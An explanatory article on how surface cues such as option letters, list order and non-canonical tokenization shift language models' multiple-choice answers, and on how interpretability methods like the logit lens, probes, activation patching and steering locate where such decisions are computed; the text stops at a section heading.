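# Whether tokenization and surface form effects reveal where language models compute their decisions

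## What a surface cue is and how researchers locate a decision inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. To find out what a model knows, prefers or judges to be right, researchers often give it forced-choice questions, in which the prompt lists a few lettered options and the model replies with one of the letters. The reply should depend on what the options say, but it also depends on surface cues, to a degree that varies widely between models. A surface cue is a feature of the prompt that leaves the question's content unchanged, such as an option's letter, its place in the list, the punctuation after the letter, or the way the software cuts a word into pieces before the model receives it. People who build and criticise tests study these effects, as do researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's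 behaviour from its internal states.

Suppose a prompt asks what a nurse should do after noticing a colleague's harmless dosing error, and lists two options, "A. Report it" followed by "B. Talk to the colleague first". The model answers A. A researcher then swaps only the letters, so the list reads "B. Report it" followed by "A. Talk to the colleague first". The model answers A again, so its choice has changed from reporting to talking even though the wording and order of the options are the same.

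That example is invented, but real models show the same effect. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited "System One" decision models, which return a choice with probabilities and write no text. Swapping two options, which changed both their letters and their positions, changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. They also cite a test in which Sun and colleagues changed the answer labels from 0 and 1 to "no" and "yes" but kept each answer's description the same. This flipped about 70% of answers in one open-weight model.

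In the nurse question, the letter may have changed how the model weighed the two actions, or it may have changed only which symbol the model produced after weighing them the same way both times. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the model values, because the judgment itself depends on typography in the first case, while in the second the judgment is sound and the questionnaire is bad. The model replies with a single letter in both cases, so the reply alone can't distinguish them.

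### From the prompt to the letter

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Tokenizers differ between models, and the results can look odd: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ as

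$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The state at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. Information that one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, which will matter below.

Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the nurse prompt, the states over the question therefore cannot depend on the option letters, which come later. But the letter just before "Report it" is available while the model processes those words, so it could affect how the model evaluates that option, though only measurement can show whether it does.

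After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The answer to the nurse question depends on the logits for "A" and "B" at the last position of the prompt. To generate more than one token, the software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again.

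### Three senses of "early" and "late"

When researchers say that a model decides "early" or that a cue acts "late", they can mean three things. One is depth, the number of layers applied so far. Another is token position, the place in the text where a computation happens, such as the end of the option list or the character just before the answer. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, "early" and "late" can also mean before and after that reasoning, respectively.

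A cue can be early or late in two senses: its position in the text and the layer that processes it. The letter in front of "Report it" enters the model at the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a token's identity is most readable in the earliest layers, then fades, and partly returns in later ones. The model can settle on an answer letter much later, in both layer and text position. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traced the choice of letter mainly to layer 24 at the final token of the prompt. An instruction in the last line of a prompt comes late in the text, but the first layer still processes it.

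Written reasoning complicates this further because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. A computation in the last layers at the first written word therefore comes before nearly all of the reasoning and can shape it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to solve a small puzzle by writing down its state after each move. They then altered the internal vector behind one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model worked out its next step from the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, against about 2% for random changes made the same way. An option's letter may similarly bias the first sentence of a model's reasoning and, through it, the later sentences. It could just as well have an effect only when the model has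 to name a letter.

A statement about where a model makes a decision needs to give the layer and token position and, for a reasoning model, whether the decision comes before, during or after the reasoning. Studies often give only some of these, which is one reason to be careful when their reported depths conflict. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) point out that earlier analyses of multiple choice intervened mostly at the last token, so they could have missed a decision the model made at an earlier token.

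### Three hypotheses about what a cue does

The selection hypothesis is that the model evaluates the content first and the cue then shifts its choice of answer. In the nurse question, the model would rank reporting above talking in both versions, but a bias toward the letter A would override that narrow lead. The evaluation hypothesis is that the cue changes the ranking itself, so the model rates reporting higher when it is labeled A. The unsettled hypothesis is that the model has no firm ranking of the two options, and any small asymmetry in the prompt determines its choice.

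A little algebra shows what the selection hypothesis predicts and also why answers alone cannot confirm it. Let $e_R$ and $e_T$ be the model's evaluations of reporting and talking, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be fixed bonuses for the two letters. If logits simply add these up, the lead of reporting over talking is

$$D_1 = (e_R - e_T) + (b_A - b_B)$$

in the original version and

$$D_2 = (e_R - e_T) - (b_A - b_B)$$

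once the letters change places. The answer flips exactly when the difference in evaluation is smaller than the difference in letter bonus. Take an evaluation lead of 0.5 and a letter lead of 0.8 (both numbers invented). Then $D_1$ is 1.3 and $D_2$ is −0.3: the model picks A twice, and the average of the two leads gives back the true 0.5. On this hypothesis a balanced test recovers the preference.

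Suppose instead that the letter A raises the model's actual evaluation of whichever action it introduces by 0.8. The leads are again 1.3 and −0.3. Because the two mechanisms produce identical scores, averaging over the two letter orders cannot distinguish them. The average is still 0.5, but it is now the mean of two different evaluations, and a user who sees only one version gets only one of them.

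The unsettled hypothesis looks easier to test, because it predicts that flips gather where the model gives its leading options nearly equal probabilities. Two studies support this prediction. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotated the options of multiple-choice questions for 41 open-weight checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, so that each option's letter and position changed together. Questions whose answers changed tended to be those whose two leading options had close probabilities in the original order. In the median case, a randomly chosen question whose answer changed had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable question about 85% of the time. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examined classification tasks with twenty options and compared the two answers in each flip with a list of three leading candidates for that question. At least one of the two answers was on the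 list in over 90% of flips.

This evidence supports the unsettled hypothesis less than it first appears to, because the inequality above also predicts that a letter bonus of fixed size will overturn small leads and leave large ones intact. Testing whether a small lead persists would separate the two hypotheses. Under the selection hypothesis, a lead of 0.5 should reappear when the question has different symbols or a different layout, once the bonuses cancel. Under the unsettled hypothesis, it should vary around zero and change sign between equivalent wordings.

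The remaining predictions concern what happens inside the model. If the selection hypothesis is right, some internal state before the answer should encode the same ranking of contents in both versions, and the versions should differ only in the later steps that produce a letter. If the cue changes the evaluation, that ranking should already differ, and so should anything else the model derives from it, such as an explanation in its own words. If nothing is settled, researchers should find no ranking that holds across versions. Different hypotheses can also be true for different questions put to the same model.

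*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends controlled prompting as a behavioural science in its own right that complements work on model internals. This division of labour seems right for surface cues. Prompting experiments establish that an effect exists and how large it is, and they can rule out many explanations with little effort. The two mechanisms with leads of 1.3 and −0.3 show where such experiments are not enough on their own.

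### Four ways of looking inside

The logit lens estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The researcher takes the residual stream vector at one layer and token position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the final layer. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, so comparing layers can show where "A" overtakes "B". Wiegreffe and colleagues explain that logits show when a layer pushes an option down, whereas after the softmax a demoted token and an average one both have probabilities near zero. Probabilities, however, show whether a token is anywhere near the top of the vocabulary.

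The main risk of the lens is that it can date a decision too late. An intermediate state need not be in the format that the last layer uses, so a choice can exist before the lens can display it. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the lens showed the largest gains for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29, although interventions located the decisive state at layer 24. The lens is also coarse in early layers and on tokenizer oddities, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), and it cannot detect computation in attention patterns or in directions that do not project onto the vocabulary. This last limit matters here because a preference for reporting over talking may not correspond to any single word.

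A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal states, without using the vocabulary. The researcher collects states from many prompts, labels each with the property of interest (say, which option the model went on to choose) and trains the classifier to predict the label. The trained probe gives a prediction for each new state, and its accuracy is measured on examples it has not seen. Training one probe per layer and position maps where the property is readable. But the classifier can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property. If the correct answer is usually option C in the training data, a probe for correctness may learn to detect C. Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which the labels are random. The gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one shows how much the probe's success depends on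 the representation rather than on its own capacity to fit anything. A more specific control for surface cues is to swap the option letters after training and check whether the probe's predictions follow the letter or the text.

Both of these methods only observe the model, whereas activation patching changes its internal states. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and stores the internal states from the first, then reruns the second with the state at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the model now outputs "Paris", the replaced state was enough to change the answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the information that distinguishes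 the prompts reached the output by another route.

To compare many such sites, researchers put the result on a common scale. Call the prompt that supplies the state the clean run and the one that receives it the corrupted run, and follow the logit of the clean run's answer throughout:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{\text{patched logit} - \text{corrupted logit}}{\text{clean logit} - \text{corrupted logit}}$$

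In a hypothetical example, the right answer is labeled A in the clean prompt, and the logit for A is 9. In the corrupted prompt, the same text is labeled C, and the logit for A falls to 3. When the researcher copies one state from the clean run into the corrupted run, the logit for A rises to 7.5. The score is (7.5 − 3) / (9 − 3) = 0.75, so this state restores three quarters of the difference. The score would be 0 if the logit stayed at 3 and 1 if it returned to 9.

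The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the patch had lowered the logit to 2.4, the score would be −0.1, meaning that the transplanted state pushed the model away from the clean answer. A patched logit of 10.2 would give a score of 1.2. If the two original runs hardly differ, the denominator is close to zero and trivial changes produce enormous scores. Wong and colleagues obtained scores above 1 at the token just before the answer and interpreted them as overshoot, meaning that the patch favoured the answer more strongly than the clean run did. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that one model scored about 1 or higher at every layer, including the earliest, and treats this as a sign of a faulty patch, arguing that a valid score cannot exceed 1. That rule is too strict because the formula allows overshoot, but the suspicion about that model still looks justified,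 since a score that is equally high at every layer doesn't show where the model computes its decision.

Patching misleads chiefly by creating states that the model would never reach by itself. Inserting a vector from one prompt among vectors from another may trigger computations that the model doesn't normally use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that draws on earlier work about this problem, measures how far each patched state lies from the usual range and flags large effects from states outside it. Also, if the two prompts differ in both letter and text, patching cannot show which of these the transplanted state carried.

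Steering adds a vector directly, without a second prompt. Researchers usually compute the vector by averaging the model's internal state over prompts that show some behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. They multiply the vector by a chosen strength, add it to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs, and measure the change in behaviour. An "approval" vector that makes a model approve more is not necessarily what the model ordinarily uses to approve.

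Shih and colleagues tested that inference with a Qwen model turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. They compared the effect of steering with the gain from patching the correct state into every layer from the chosen one onward. Steering achieved 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but with vectors 77 and 26 times as large as the change that naturally occurs at that layer. With vectors of natural size, it achieved only 0.7% and 1.7%. So a vector can control a behaviour without resembling anything the model does when it behaves that way without steering. In a further test, they kept the task and assigned new labels to its outputs. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label. This matters for studies of stated values, because a vector built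 from "approve" and "disapprove" answers may carry both approval and a preference for the word "approve".

A steering vector can also have the wrong sign. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that one popular kind pushed the model away from the intended behaviour in most layers on three of four tasks.

### Why a readable property may go unused

A probe may be able to read the chosen option from a model's state even if the model doesn't use it there. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information that one later component uses once can stay readable long after it has stopped affecting anything. Other information is readable only because it correlates with information the model does use.

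Small models show this clearly because researchers can know the right algorithm in advance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read three quantities from the networks' states: the depth of nesting, a distance within the bracket structure, and the bracket currently waiting for its partner. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely changed performance, but blocking attention to the waiting bracket destroyed it.

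*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ran a similar test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a probe for true and false statements. It broke the probe's direction into many smaller features and removed them in groups of equal size. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The rankings of features by importance to the probe and by importance to the model overlapped by only about 12%. An accurate probe can therefore rely mostly on features that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

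A state can also strongly affect a model's output when a probe can barely read the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such states in the middle layers of a vision model that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the same positions, but changing the states there did not affect the predicted count. A researcher who used probe accuracy to locate the decision would have picked the wrong layers.

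Multiple-choice questions have the same gap. Wong and colleagues, who argue that models first pick an option and only later find its letter, could read the winning option from the states at the end of the option list. Patching the part of the state that their probe used had almost no effect there, but it had a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. The earlier signal may be a by-product, or the model may hold the same information in several places, so that changing one copy has little effect, or the signal may matter in a form that the probe's few directions do not capture. Barez and colleagues make the general point that, because of redundancy, removing information without changing the output does not establish that the model had no use for it. A null result from patching rules out only one site and one set of directions, so a researcher would have to patch the other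 places that could hold an early evaluation to rule it out altogether.

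## How the first layers rebuild words that the tokenizer has split

Surface cues can act as early as the tokenizer, before the model has computed anything. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Developers build the vocabulary by starting from single bytes (one per English letter) and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so it always splits a given string into the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. But the smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, so other token sequences can spell the same string. The word "table" is normally one token, but a researcher can bypass the tokenizer and feed the model "ta" followed by "ble". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Broken Tokens?* (2025).

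This makes splitting an unusually clean surface cue because, unlike a typo or a new wording, a new split leaves every letter in place. Models also need to handle split words in ordinary use, because most rare words have no token of their own. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) gives the example of "encodings", which GPT-4 receives as "enc" and "odings", or as "EN", "COD" and "INGS" when the user types it in capitals.

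### Attention and feed-forward layers divide the work

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, puts such words back together. They took 8,933 English words that its tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially. The model's state for the intact word then served as the reference for the split one. Their measure of success, which they call canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and the residual stream at the whole word:

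$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Busigin and Pinter read both vectors at layer 30, just before the last layer reshapes the state to predict the next token. They count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer.

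Similar vectors can still lead to different predictions, so they also compared the most likely next token after the split word with the one after the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time in the best-reconstructed fifth of splits and 24% of the time in the worst fifth.

Whether the model recovers the word "advanced" depends on where it is split. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the whole word, such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it treats the "d" as the start of a new word and predicts "raft" and "iet", which would make "draft" and "diet". Oddly, the split that fails is the grammatical one, between the verb and its ending. The same happens with "shown", where "sh" and "own" work but "show" and "n" lead the model toward "nights". In four of the six failures that Busigin and Pinter print, the last piece is a single letter.

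To find out which component does the rebuilding, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece. They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each of two kinds. In the first kind, the splits share the last piece. The pieces "po" and "or" reconstruct "poor" well (canonicity 0.91), while "err" and "or" reconstruct "error" badly (0.48). Since both runs have the same token at the last position, any difference there must come from the earlier piece, and only attention can carry it across. In the second kind, the splits share the first piece. The pieces "fo" and "lder" reconstruct "folder" well (0.94), while "fo" and "od" reconstruct "food" badly (0.51). The information available to attention is nearly the same in both runs, so the outcome must depend on what the model does with the last piece.

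They then patched the output of one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the state for "err" and "or" moved toward "poor". Patching before layer 1 had no effect. Patching the attention output in layer 1 had a larger effect than patching any other single component. On average, it raised similarity to the donor word from 0.44 to 0.69, closing about 53% of the gap to the successful split's 0.91. The patched run's prediction also matched the donor word's next token 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%, while a patch from an unrelated word reached only 3.9%.

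Attention in layer 1 also passes information between ordinary neighbouring words, but the effect is much smaller. On a measure that works for both cases, the same patch closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

In pairs that share the first piece, the attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, whereas replacing the feed-forward output in layer 1 closed 53%. Attention thus brings a faint signal about the earlier piece to the position of the last piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece to build the word. Three attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) carry most of the signal, and their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the whole word's input vector.

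In earlier work, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (*From Tokens to Words*, 2024) proposed that this second step is a lookup, in which feed-forward layers retrieve the word from an internal lexicon. If each lookup either succeeds or fails, weakening the feed-forward output should have little effect until some threshold. Busigin and Pinter found no threshold when they scaled the layer 1 output up and down. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output removed to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined at higher strengths. Since canonicity was still 0.78 without that output, other layers must do much of the rebuilding.

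The two studies, both of Llama 2 7B, also seem to disagree about depth. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts" and applied a version of the logit lens that uses the model's input vectors. At the last piece, the lens recovered the whole word in most cases only from about layer 8, and the share peaked at over 80% around layer 15. The difference in methods probably explains most of this disagreement, since the lens can detect a computation at a later layer than patching does.

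Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild, because the middle pieces relay information from the first. Busigin and Pinter found that the state at the last piece could close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Across twelve models from eight families, reconstruction occurred in the first 6% to 30% of layers. Its depth correlated with how a model represents word order, not with the model's size. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, reached the 80% mark within 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. With either encoding, reconstruction ends well before layer 24 of 32, where the choice of an answer letter became decisive in Olmo 7B Instruct.

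These results cover only words that also exist as a single token, because the method compares the split word with its intact version. Rare words and names usually have no single-token version. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words by inserting the hidden state at the word's last token into a new prompt and asking the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 7B could do this for 77% of the words using the state from at least one layer.

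### Answers depend on the rebuilt words

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model uses the words it rebuilds by giving Llama 2 7B split country names and asking for the capitals. The model answered 88% correctly. When they deleted the few feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random lowered it to 74%.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, extended the test to whole questions, which they fed to three models one character at a time. From a chosen layer to the last, they removed the part of the residual stream that pointed toward each whole word, at the positions of that word's characters. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers, but hardly changed when it started late. Blocking attention among a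 word's characters produced the same pattern. Starting early also removes more in total, so the early layers may not account for the whole loss, but the results do show that accuracy no longer depends on the rebuilt words in the late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the words was very damaging early on, when only about a quarter of them were readable, and hardly mattered later, when most were.

The share of words that become readable in a model's layers is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy different models lose when words are split. On an easy science test, at most 54% of words became readable in any layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points when the input was split into single characters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share reached 70%, but accuracy fell by 35.8 points. Model size is a more consistent predictor within a family. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 24.5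 points on the same test.

### How much performance survives

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on 20 benchmarks, mostly in English, using three instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on requests and replies. They split the prompts either at random or into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept the most of its normal performance, with 93.4% under random splits and 90.8% with single characters.

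*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar comparison on six tasks in 27 languages. Random splits reduced scores by an average of 23.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. The table shows these losses as the share of performance each model kept.

| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
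|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |

Only Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and it did worse in the multilingual one. The tasks differ, so language may not explain the whole gap, but the results for individual languages also suggest that it matters. Non-canonical splits usually make a prompt longer, which could itself hurt performance, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tested splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. On multilingual science questions, accuracy went from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and rose slightly in French, but it fell from 45.6% to 41.1% in Basque and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian.

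A small loss does not always mean that a model copes well. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Tamil and several other languages almost into single characters, leaving few other ways to split them. For many Armenian sentences, there is only one. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left these languages out of their main comparison.

The percentages can also understate the damage. On a harder science test, OLMo-2-7B fell from 77.0% to 39.6% under random splits, which counts as keeping about half its performance. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 52 points to 14.6, little more than a quarter of its original size.

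The studies disagree on whether multiple choice is especially fragile. Zheng and colleagues found that all three models they tested kept more of their performance on short written answers than on multiple choice. They suggest that a longer reply helps because the model soon has its own, normally tokenized words to build on. Ghosh and Jyothi found written answers more fragile on their tasks.

### What remains of the split after repair

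Even a model that recovers the right word may retain some trace of how the word was split. Zheng and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words that they had split in unusual ways, and it succeeded 92% of the time. But when they showed it a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word that had been split unusually, it picked out the misspelling only 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model could not reliably tell an unusual split from a spelling mistake.

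The base model, the version without instruction tuning, repeated words about as well (91%), but base models wrote garbled replies to prompts split into single characters, with spellings like "haviin". According to Zheng and colleagues, a base model continues the apparent misspellings, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently whatever the request looks like. A model can therefore write a bad reply even when it has recovered the words correctly.

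Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B programming prompts split into tokens in different ways and measured how far each split moved the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Over the course of training, these shifts became smaller in the early and middle layers without disappearing, but grew in the final layer. This growth may be a matter of scale, because the final state in their analysis differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step. The remaining differences still affected the output. With random sampling switched off, the instruction-tuned model wrote differently structured programs for different splits of the same prompt, and it solved some tasks only with a non-canonical split.

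The trace that a split leaves is sometimes useful. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B solved 36.5% of additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers when its tokenizer grouped digits in threes from the left, and 70.2% when they grouped the digits from the right, as commas do in written English. Grouping from the right gives the later layers better input for this arithmetic.

Haslett's experiments suggest that ordinary, canonical tokens can also distort meaning. Many Chinese characters contain a component called a semantic radical, which often hints at the character's meaning. Characters with the same radical often begin with the same token, but so do some characters with different radicals. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, for example, the characters for "camel" (with the "horse" radical) and "tailbone" (with the "bone" radical) share their first token. Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and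 Llama 3.1 70B whether characters shared a radical, how similar their meanings were and which of five was the odd one out. In all three tasks, mismatches between tokens and radicals systematically distorted the answers. Mismatches between tokens and word endings had a similar effect on odd-one-out choices in 12 European languages. These experiments compare different characters and words, so they are less tightly controlled than comparisons between two splits of one string, but they test the tokens that users' prompts produce.

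### What a split word can do to a choice between options

If a researcher splits the word "Report" in the nurse question and the early layers rebuild it well, the later layers receive nearly the same state as usual. Most of the difference is gone before the model compares reporting with talking, so the split can do little to change how it evaluates the options or which letter it selects. If the repair fails, the later layers receive a different concept, as they do after "advance" and "d". The model may then rank the options differently because it has, in effect, misread one of them, which would be poor evidence that its values depend on typography. Averaging over many splits would not help much, because some of the answers would be to a different question.

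Even when the first layers rebuild a split word well, some difference from an unsplit word remains. Later positions can still attend to the separate pieces, and they start doing so in the first layers, before the word is fully rebuilt.

None of these studies reports results on moral judgments or preferences, so whether such remnants matter for values is still unknown. Most of their benchmark questions have a correct answer, which a capable model may favour by a wide margin. In a dilemma, a model can favour two options almost equally, so a smaller disturbance might reverse its choice. A test using dilemmas would need to measure how often the model gives the same answer to the same dilemma under different splits, rather than accuracy.

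Busigin and Pinter trained a linear probe on the layer 2 states of Llama 2 7B to separate the best-rebuilt fifth of words from the worst. Given one word from each group, the probe ranked the pair correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in running text. A researcher could give a model the same dilemma tokenized in many ways and use such a probe to check whether the model had rebuilt the important words each time. If the answer changed only when the probe indicated a failed repair, misreading would be the likely cause. If it changed just as often after successful repair, that would point to the remaining traces of the split, or to a preference too weak to withstand them.

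## How a model chooses an option and then finds its letter

To answer a lettered question, a model has to choose an option and produce its letter. Researchers call the second step symbol binding, and a model can fail at it even when it can identify the right answer. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a broad four-option exam to three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They scored each size by the letter it chose and, separately, by the answer text it chose. The model with 7 billion parameters got 26% by letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% by letter and 65% by text.

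They also asked the models questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four listed word fragments is "concent". Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones divided their probability evenly among A, B, C and D, so they had learned to reply with a letter but not how to find the right one.

Wiegreffe and colleagues saw this skill appear during training. Their simplest prompt contains the statement that corn is yellow, a question about corn's colour and a list of four colours. The accuracy of the base version of Olmo 7B on such questions rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while the model still did badly on harder tests. A wrong letter is therefore weak evidence that a model misjudged the options, at least in small or partly trained models.

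### Heads that copy the right letter

Most research on symbol binding looks at attention heads. At each position m, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position n up to m. The match determines how much of each position's value vector the head copies:

$$a_{m,n} = \frac{\exp(q_m \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le m} \exp(q_m \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n}\, v_n$$

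Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights $a_{m,n}$ add up to 1. The queries and keys determine these weights, which set how much of each position's value goes into the head's output. If almost all the weight falls on one position, the head copies the value from there.

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and feed-forward layer adds directly to the logit of the right letter. Just 45 of these components supplied 80% of the positive contributions. The most interesting were the "correct letter heads", which attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy that letter into the output.

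Each letter comes before its option's text, and attention only reaches backwards, so the state at "A" cannot contain a judgment of "Report it". A correct letter head therefore cannot find its target just from a "correct" mark at the letter, and information about the chosen option has to reach the last token some other way. Lieberum and colleagues found heads, which they named content gatherers, that probably carry this information. They attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text. Patching one of them, in layer 24, had the most consistent effect on which letter the correct letter heads then attended to.

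The correct letter heads seem to use both an option's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and the keys formed four clusters, one for each option. If the clusters represented only "first item", "second item" and so on, the compressed heads should work with any letters. With random capitals instead of A to D, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the measure of prediction error. With digits, Chinchilla could hardly do the task, and these heads did not seem to help.

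Smaller, open models were similar. Wiegreffe and colleagues had traced the choice of letter in Olmo 7B Instruct mainly to layer 24 at the last token, and a single attention head in that layer produced the effect. Feed-forward layers raised the logits of all four letters together and did little to favour one over another.

Unusual option labels delayed the answer. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D. They then switched abruptly to the correct letter, at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. When the options were labeled with digits, the probability of A to D stayed negligible throughout.

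Two patching experiments in Olmo hint at the reason. In one, the correct option moved to a different position but the symbols were still A to D, and the patch took effect at layer 24. In the other, the correct option stayed in the same position but digits replaced the letters, and the key layer was 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option, and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

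### Separating an option's place from its letter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They hypothesized that a model first computes the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position.

Suppose one prompt labels its options A to D and the third option is correct, so the answer is C. A second prompt labels its options Q, Z, R and X and the first option is correct, so the answer is Q. A researcher copies part of the model's internal state from the second prompt and puts it into the model's run on the first. If that part encodes the correct option's letter, the model should answer Q. If it encodes the correct option's position, the model should answer A, the first letter in the first prompt. An answer of A would be hard to explain otherwise, since A isn't the correct answer to either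 prompt.

Mueller and colleagues trained a search method to find directions in the residual stream that behave like the place. On colour questions, transplanting these directions at the best layer gave the predicted answer in 93% of tests in Gemma-2 2B, 91% in Llama-3.1 8B and 100% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. On easy science questions, the figures were 88% for Gemma and 84% for Llama. In Gemma, the place was available in the middle layers, first at the right option's letter and then at the last token of the prompt.

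These strong results show that a model can answer by choosing an option's position and then finding the letter there. They don't show that it always does, because the search looked for directions that produce the predicted answers and the tests left out questions the model got wrong.

Other research on binding suggests that models may use more than one method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how models connect words in sentences such as "Tim loves tea". It proposes that they use position, the word's partner in the sentence, and a pointer that leads from a word back to itself. The pointer helps because "tea" comes after "Tim", so the model cannot copy "tea" back to the earlier word. Similarly, in an option list, the text "Report it" cannot affect the state at the letter before it, but the state at the end of "Report it" can hold a copy of that letter. A model could therefore find the winning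 option's letter by the option's place in the list or read the letter directly from the option.

### The winner is readable before its letter

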